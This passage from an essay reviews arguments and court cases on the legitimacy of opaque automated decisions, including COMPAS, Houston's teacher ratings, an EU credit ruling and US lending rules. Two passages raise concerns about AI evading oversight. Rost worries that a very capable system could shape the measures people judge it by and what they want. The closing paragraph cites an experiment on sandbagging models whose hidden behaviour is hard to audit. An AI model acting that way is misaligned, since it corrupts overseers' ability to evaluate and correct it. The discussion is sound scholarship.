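The philosophical critics mostly accept that a system achieves good results. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) deny this for a large class of systems. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Most credit models fit this definition.

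They imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts who will have an accident. The state hopes to license 10 per cent more teenagers and still cut their accidents by 15 per cent. But living in a rich neighbourhood predicts safe driving, so families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass conclude that they are safe drivers and take more risks. The safety gains disappear. Teenagers who fail don't know why, and parents can't plan when to buy a car.

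Wang and colleagues list seven common faults, including that a good prediction may not show what to do about it, that the thing predicted may differ from what people care about, and that people may game the system. They found at least partial evidence of every fault in each of the eight real applications they examined, which included tools for criminal justice, hiring and lending. They conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to justify using them before critics have to prove any harm. They argue that the public accepted these systems because of promises about accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that people who break such promises exceed the power the public gave them.

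The evidence varies in strength. For Upstart, which predicts whether borrowers will repay, it was only partial or circumstantial on six of the seven faults. Wang and colleagues accept that less justification is needed when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

Stone and Mittelstadt cite an earlier version of the paper as an example of confusing legitimacy with qualities such as accuracy and fairness. The criticism seems a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues claim only that a system must achieve its stated goals to be legitimate, not that achieving them is enough. Their claim is also awkward for anyone who accepts the fifth premise, since a person who thinks only good results matter should be the first to ask whether a system delivers them.

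### Accepting power and having reason to accept it

Two works from 2026 treat opacity itself as the problem. In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that regulators can no longer ask only whether a decision was accurate or fair, and must also govern how systems reach decisions, through technical audits, meaningful explanations and clear rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Marwala writes that even a statistically optimal decision can be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

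A government could meet two of these three demands without understanding the model. It can let people contest a decision by giving them a fresh hearing, and it can make a named official answer for the result. Marwala also proposes "intelligence symmetry", under which citizens would have access to AI tools powerful enough to scrutinise the systems that govern them. These tools could help a great deal with checking records and finding patterns of error. But a citizen who can't follow either the governing system or the tool would have to trust the tool, so she would still need a reason to think it reliable and independent.

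Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls opacity a defect of legitimacy, using "legitimacy" as many sociologists do, to mean a widespread belief among people under a power that it is rightful. People who can't see why a system acted tend to regard even its correct decisions as arbitrary. Abiri does not think anyone must be able to analyse every output in detail. Where such analysis is impossible, institutions can publish principles that say what the system is for and what it will not do, send short letters explaining decisions with serious consequences, and offer a review that can change the result.

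These are sensible proposals, but people's belief that a power is rightful is an unreliable guide to whether it is. Abiri reports a survey in China in which people regarded policies as more legitimate when authorities followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as letting people have a say, had a larger effect. An institution could therefore write courteous letters to win acceptance for a power it should not have. Abiri recognises this danger and wants the rules to come from bodies that the public already regards as entitled to make them.

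### Who can judge the measures

Marwala and Abiri are mainly concerned with systems like those in use today. Rost considers a system far more capable than any human institution, which governs one limited area, such as compliance with treaties. People can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost asks six questions about such an arrangement:

- Is its authority legitimate?
- Can people hold it to account?
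- Can they correct it or shut it down?
- Are they free from domination by it?
- Does it stay within the area where it is needed?
- Could society cope if it failed?

Rost finds that the system would fail on four of these however well engineers built it. Better institutions might keep its mandate narrow and prevent its failure from becoming a catastrophe. But Rost thinks legitimacy and freedom from domination would require new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds.

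Accountability would also weaken. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. These checks are partly independent, so one can work when another fails. Rost argues that every check on a vastly more capable system depends on whether people can evaluate what it does, so the checks fail together.

Rost argues that the test can be passed, because its questions give varied answers about existing institutions. This is a reply to the objection that Rost defines the system as incomprehensible and then asks people to comprehend it. The conclusion about legitimacy still depends on the system being incomprehensible and not merely opaque, since Rost accepts that better tools could remove opacity. Nobody has shown that human minds could never follow the mechanisms of advanced AI, so this part of the argument is conditional.

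Rost has a further argument aimed at people who would judge such a system only by its results.

1. To call the system legitimate because of its results, people must evaluate those results independently of it.
2. To do this, they need measures that capture what they value.
3. To know whether the measures do so, they must understand how the measures relate to their values.
4. The system may understand this better than any person, and may be the only one able to judge.

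People would then have to ask the system whether the standard they judge it by is a good one, which Rost calls a regress.

Officials judged the formula for British exam grades by how closely its results matched the grades of earlier years, and by this measure it did well. The public rejected the measure. Students knew what grades they had expected, and once people saw which schools had lost most, they could judge that the pattern was unfair. They could see, without the formula's abilities or even much statistics, that matching past averages was a poor way to be fair to individual students.

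Step 4 is therefore false for some outcomes. Vredenburgh observes that people are often the best judges of their own interests and values, so they have a standard that doesn't come from the system. They can also judge a measure without being able to design a better one, just as someone can tell that a shoe hurts without knowing how to make shoes. Comparing several crude measures may also reveal faults in them, as when the average grade looked right but the results for state schools did not.

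This was an easy case, however, because the results arrived all at once, students could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and officials explained what they had done. Students who saw only their own grades could not have known that large state schools had fared worst. If the formula had lowered a few grades slightly each year, perhaps nobody would have noticed. The formula also could not influence its critics. Rost worries that a much more capable system could anticipate how people will measure its performance and shape the figures, and that it might also shape what people want.

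The regress is therefore a serious problem when people can't experience the results, or when the system controls what they learn about those results. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess its results. Directing ships into a harbour would probably qualify, as long as someone other than the system recorded the collisions. Planning a country's economy for the next 50 years would not, because most people who could judge the results would be living with decisions they had never had a chance to reject.

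## Legal rights to reasons for automated decisions

Courts and legislators have had to decide whether people have a right to an explanation while philosophers still disagree about it. A convicted man, a group of teachers and a mobile phone customer each went to court over scores they could not check, with very different results.

### A sentence and a secret score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

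Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis argued he could not tell whether the scores were accurate. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 answers listed in it, such as his 12 previous arrests. The sentencing judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

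The court did not make Northpointe disclose anything. It required future reports to include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that some studies suggest bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

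The obstacle in this case was secrecy. The formula may not be hard to understand, since Justice Shirley Abrahamson's concurring opinion cited a study in which four facts about a person, including age and number of arrests, worked as well as COMPAS. But she wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk or only compared men with other men. The court still ruled that using gender made COMPAS more accurate. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

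The warnings may not help much. Strandburg (2019) points out in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that an official can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without understanding the basis for it, but can't sensibly decide whether to depart from a suggested sentence without knowing the basis for that suggestion. Loomis's judge said that the COMPAS scores reinforced the other evidence, including his criminal history. The scores rest largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted some facts twice. The judge also couldn't rely on local results to make up for not knowing how the scores were produced, because no Wisconsin study had tested how well they predicted reoffending.

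### Teachers who could not check their ratings

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly on their pupils' test progress. The software company SAS calculated the scores by a secret method. It divided each teacher's estimated effect on pupils by the estimate's margin of error, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher with −1.99 was in a higher category than one with −2.01, although the difference was meaningless. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

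The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed their main claim to go to trial. Under the US Constitution, a public employer that dismisses a teacher with a protected job has to give reasons detailed enough for her to show any error. Houston's teachers could not show errors in their scores. The district had never checked the scores itself, and an expert with far more access to the software than any teacher would have had could not reproduce them.

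Secrecy was the main obstacle, but a teacher could not have checked her score with the formula alone. She would also have needed the data behind every other teacher's score, because the scores depended on one another. Correcting one teacher's data could therefore change everyone else's result. The district refused to recalculate individual scores, partly because it would have had to pay for the whole analysis again.

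The court did not want to force SAS to reveal its method either. It held that when a secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the right remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement ended Houston's use of such scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

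The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that the scores measured teaching too badly to be used rationally, but the court said that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The ruling therefore protected a teacher's ability to check that SAS had calculated her score correctly, but not her interest in a score that measured good teaching.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as inadequate. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that the agency had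 not provided this information, and a second court then asked what the agency had to do.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes disclosure would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake.

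Dun & Bradstreet relied on secrecy, but the ruling also deals with complexity. The court wanted an explanation that would let the customer challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. A complete trace of someone's file through thousands of decision trees would therefore fail the legal test, even though it would be the most complete causal account of the decision possible.

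### The duties in force

The GDPR's duty to give reasons applies when a company makes a decision with serious effects by automated means alone. The person affected can also state her case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU court held that a credit agency itself makes such a decision if lenders rely heavily on its scores, so a lender and an agency can't each avoid the duty by saying the other made the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, which could affect someone who wants evidence for a lawsuit.

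Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk AI system. This category includes most systems that score people's creditworthiness. A loan applicant can ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right.

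It has become less clear when she can start to do so. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 would have applied from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. In the Commission's draft, the delay covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not the one that contains Article 86. An applicant could argue that her right already exists, and a lender could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

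Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If it used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and disclose any score it relied on. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, warned that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex for it to identify the reasons.

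However, the official commentary on those rules allows the reasons to be very brief. It suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model starts every applicant at 80 points and approves anyone with a final score of at least 65. It subtracts 5 points for a late payment and 4 for high card balances. It also subtracts 20 points for several recent credit applications if the applicant's card balances are low, but only 5 if they are high. A woman with low balances, one late payment and several recent applications scores 55, so the bank refuses her a loan. The table shows the score she would have had if one fact in her file had been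 different.

| Her file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 55 | Refused |
| Without the late payment | 60 | Refused |
| With high card balances | 66 | Approved |
| Without the recent applications | 75 | Approved |

In America, an applicant who is refused credit might receive a letter giving two reasons: the number of recent credit inquiries and a late payment. If she found that the late payment was a mistake, she could have it removed from her credit report. But the letter would not show that her score would still be 5 points too low.

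In the EU, the bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had not recently applied for credit elsewhere. This is more useful because she could wait a few months and try again. She could also ask for a member of staff to reconsider her application.

Neither explanation would necessarily include her low card balances, which lowered her score by 11 points. A bank that ranked its reasons by changing one fact at a time would have to list the low balances second, ahead of the late payment. Most customers would find this baffling, since low balances help anyone who has not made several recent applications.

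She also wouldn't learn why this combination counts so heavily against her. Perhaps many past borrowers who had hardly used their cards and then suddenly applied for a lot of credit had just lost their jobs. If she knew that, she could explain that she still had her job and had only been comparing car loans. The bank may not know the reason either. It can work out everything in the table by running the model on altered files to see which facts change the score. That is enough to meet its duties under both systems, even if it doesn't know how the model came to weigh those facts as it does.

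### A rule that starts from results

Disparate-impact law starts from results across groups instead of the reasons for one decision. It can treat a practice as discrimination even if nobody intended to discriminate. The US Supreme Court adopted this approach in 1971, in a case about a power company whose job requirements excluded many Black applicants and had not been shown to predict job performance.

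Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants. A claimant has to show that the lender's model causes the gap. The lender can defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The claimant can still win by showing that another model would meet that need with a smaller gap.

None of this requires understanding the model. Engineers can search for an alternative by training many models and comparing their results. The complex model that Blattner and colleagues adjusted with a targeted summary would be a candidate, although the lender could object that it predicted repayment less accurately and so did not meet the need equally well.

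Under American employment law, someone who sues over a gap in outcomes between groups must normally identify the particular practice that causes it. But if the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

Disparate-impact law does little for an individual whom a model wrongly refuses, since approval rates may be identical across groups. It has also lost much of its federal support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, and in 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers them. Claims about mortgages remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own laws. The CFPB left the duty to give reasons in place, so an applicant refused a credit card still gets a letter explaining why, but it is now much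 harder to challenge a pattern of refusals.

### Whether AI could be easier to review than officials

These laws mostly assume that automation makes decisions harder to review. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could eventually make government decisions easier to review than they are now. As American agencies took on more technical work, judges became less able to tell whether the agencies' decisions were right, so they checked instead whether an agency had kept records, given reasons and answered objections. This review creates a lot of paperwork. A recent revision of one air-quality standard, which changed a single number, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

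Caputo thinks AI might let courts return to the substance of decisions:

1. Nobody can verify that the reasons an official gives are the ones that moved her, and she may not know herself.
2. Researchers can inspect what happens inside a neural network in ways that they can't inspect a brain.
3. If their methods become reliable, reviewers could check whether a system considered what the law requires and ignored what it forbids.
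4. Other AI systems could check every decision, where human reviewers can only sample.
5. Courts could then rely less on procedure and paperwork.

The first step is well supported, since people in the experiment with swapped photographs sincerely explained choices they had not made. The second is also true, but people can have access to a network's internal activity without understanding it. Caputo concedes that current techniques give limited insight into large models, that researchers disagree about when their interpretations mean anything, and that the techniques may never improve enough to support the argument. For now, Caputo writes, the reasons for an advanced AI system's decision exist, "if anywhere", in patterns that people can't interpret. The claim is therefore about what may become possible, and is no reason to think that today's systems are easier to review than officials.

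Caputo's practical proposals do not depend on such progress. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, data, test results, known faults and changes, and who is responsible for it. If the agency met a defined audit standard, including independent verification, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. People could still challenge the decision by identifying specific flaws. Houston's school district, which never checked its scores, would not have earned that presumption. A dossier on COMPAS would have made it obvious that the tool lacked a Wisconsin study before anyone used it in sentencing.

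The agency would also have to announce important changes to a system, including changes in the information the system relies on. Suppose a model for disability benefits used to depend mainly on work history and now depends on medical evidence. It might approve as many claims as before, so an overseer who only counted approvals would not notice the change. But claimants would need to know about it, because they would have to send in different documents.

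Caputo admits that most of this is procedure again and could just add more paperwork, but argues that an agency can reuse an audit across many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of what it covers. If the cost grows just as fast, Caputo accepts that the proposal fails.

How hard it is to audit automated decisions will probably depend on the fault. Auditors can find wrongly refused benefits fairly easily, because there are many similar cases and people can check the answers. Hidden behaviour is much harder to find, as the UK AI Security Institute's experiment with sandbagging models showed. Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions, such as those about benefits, but thinks that even an easily inspected AI cannot settle disputes about values, such as how much a country should pay for cleaner air.
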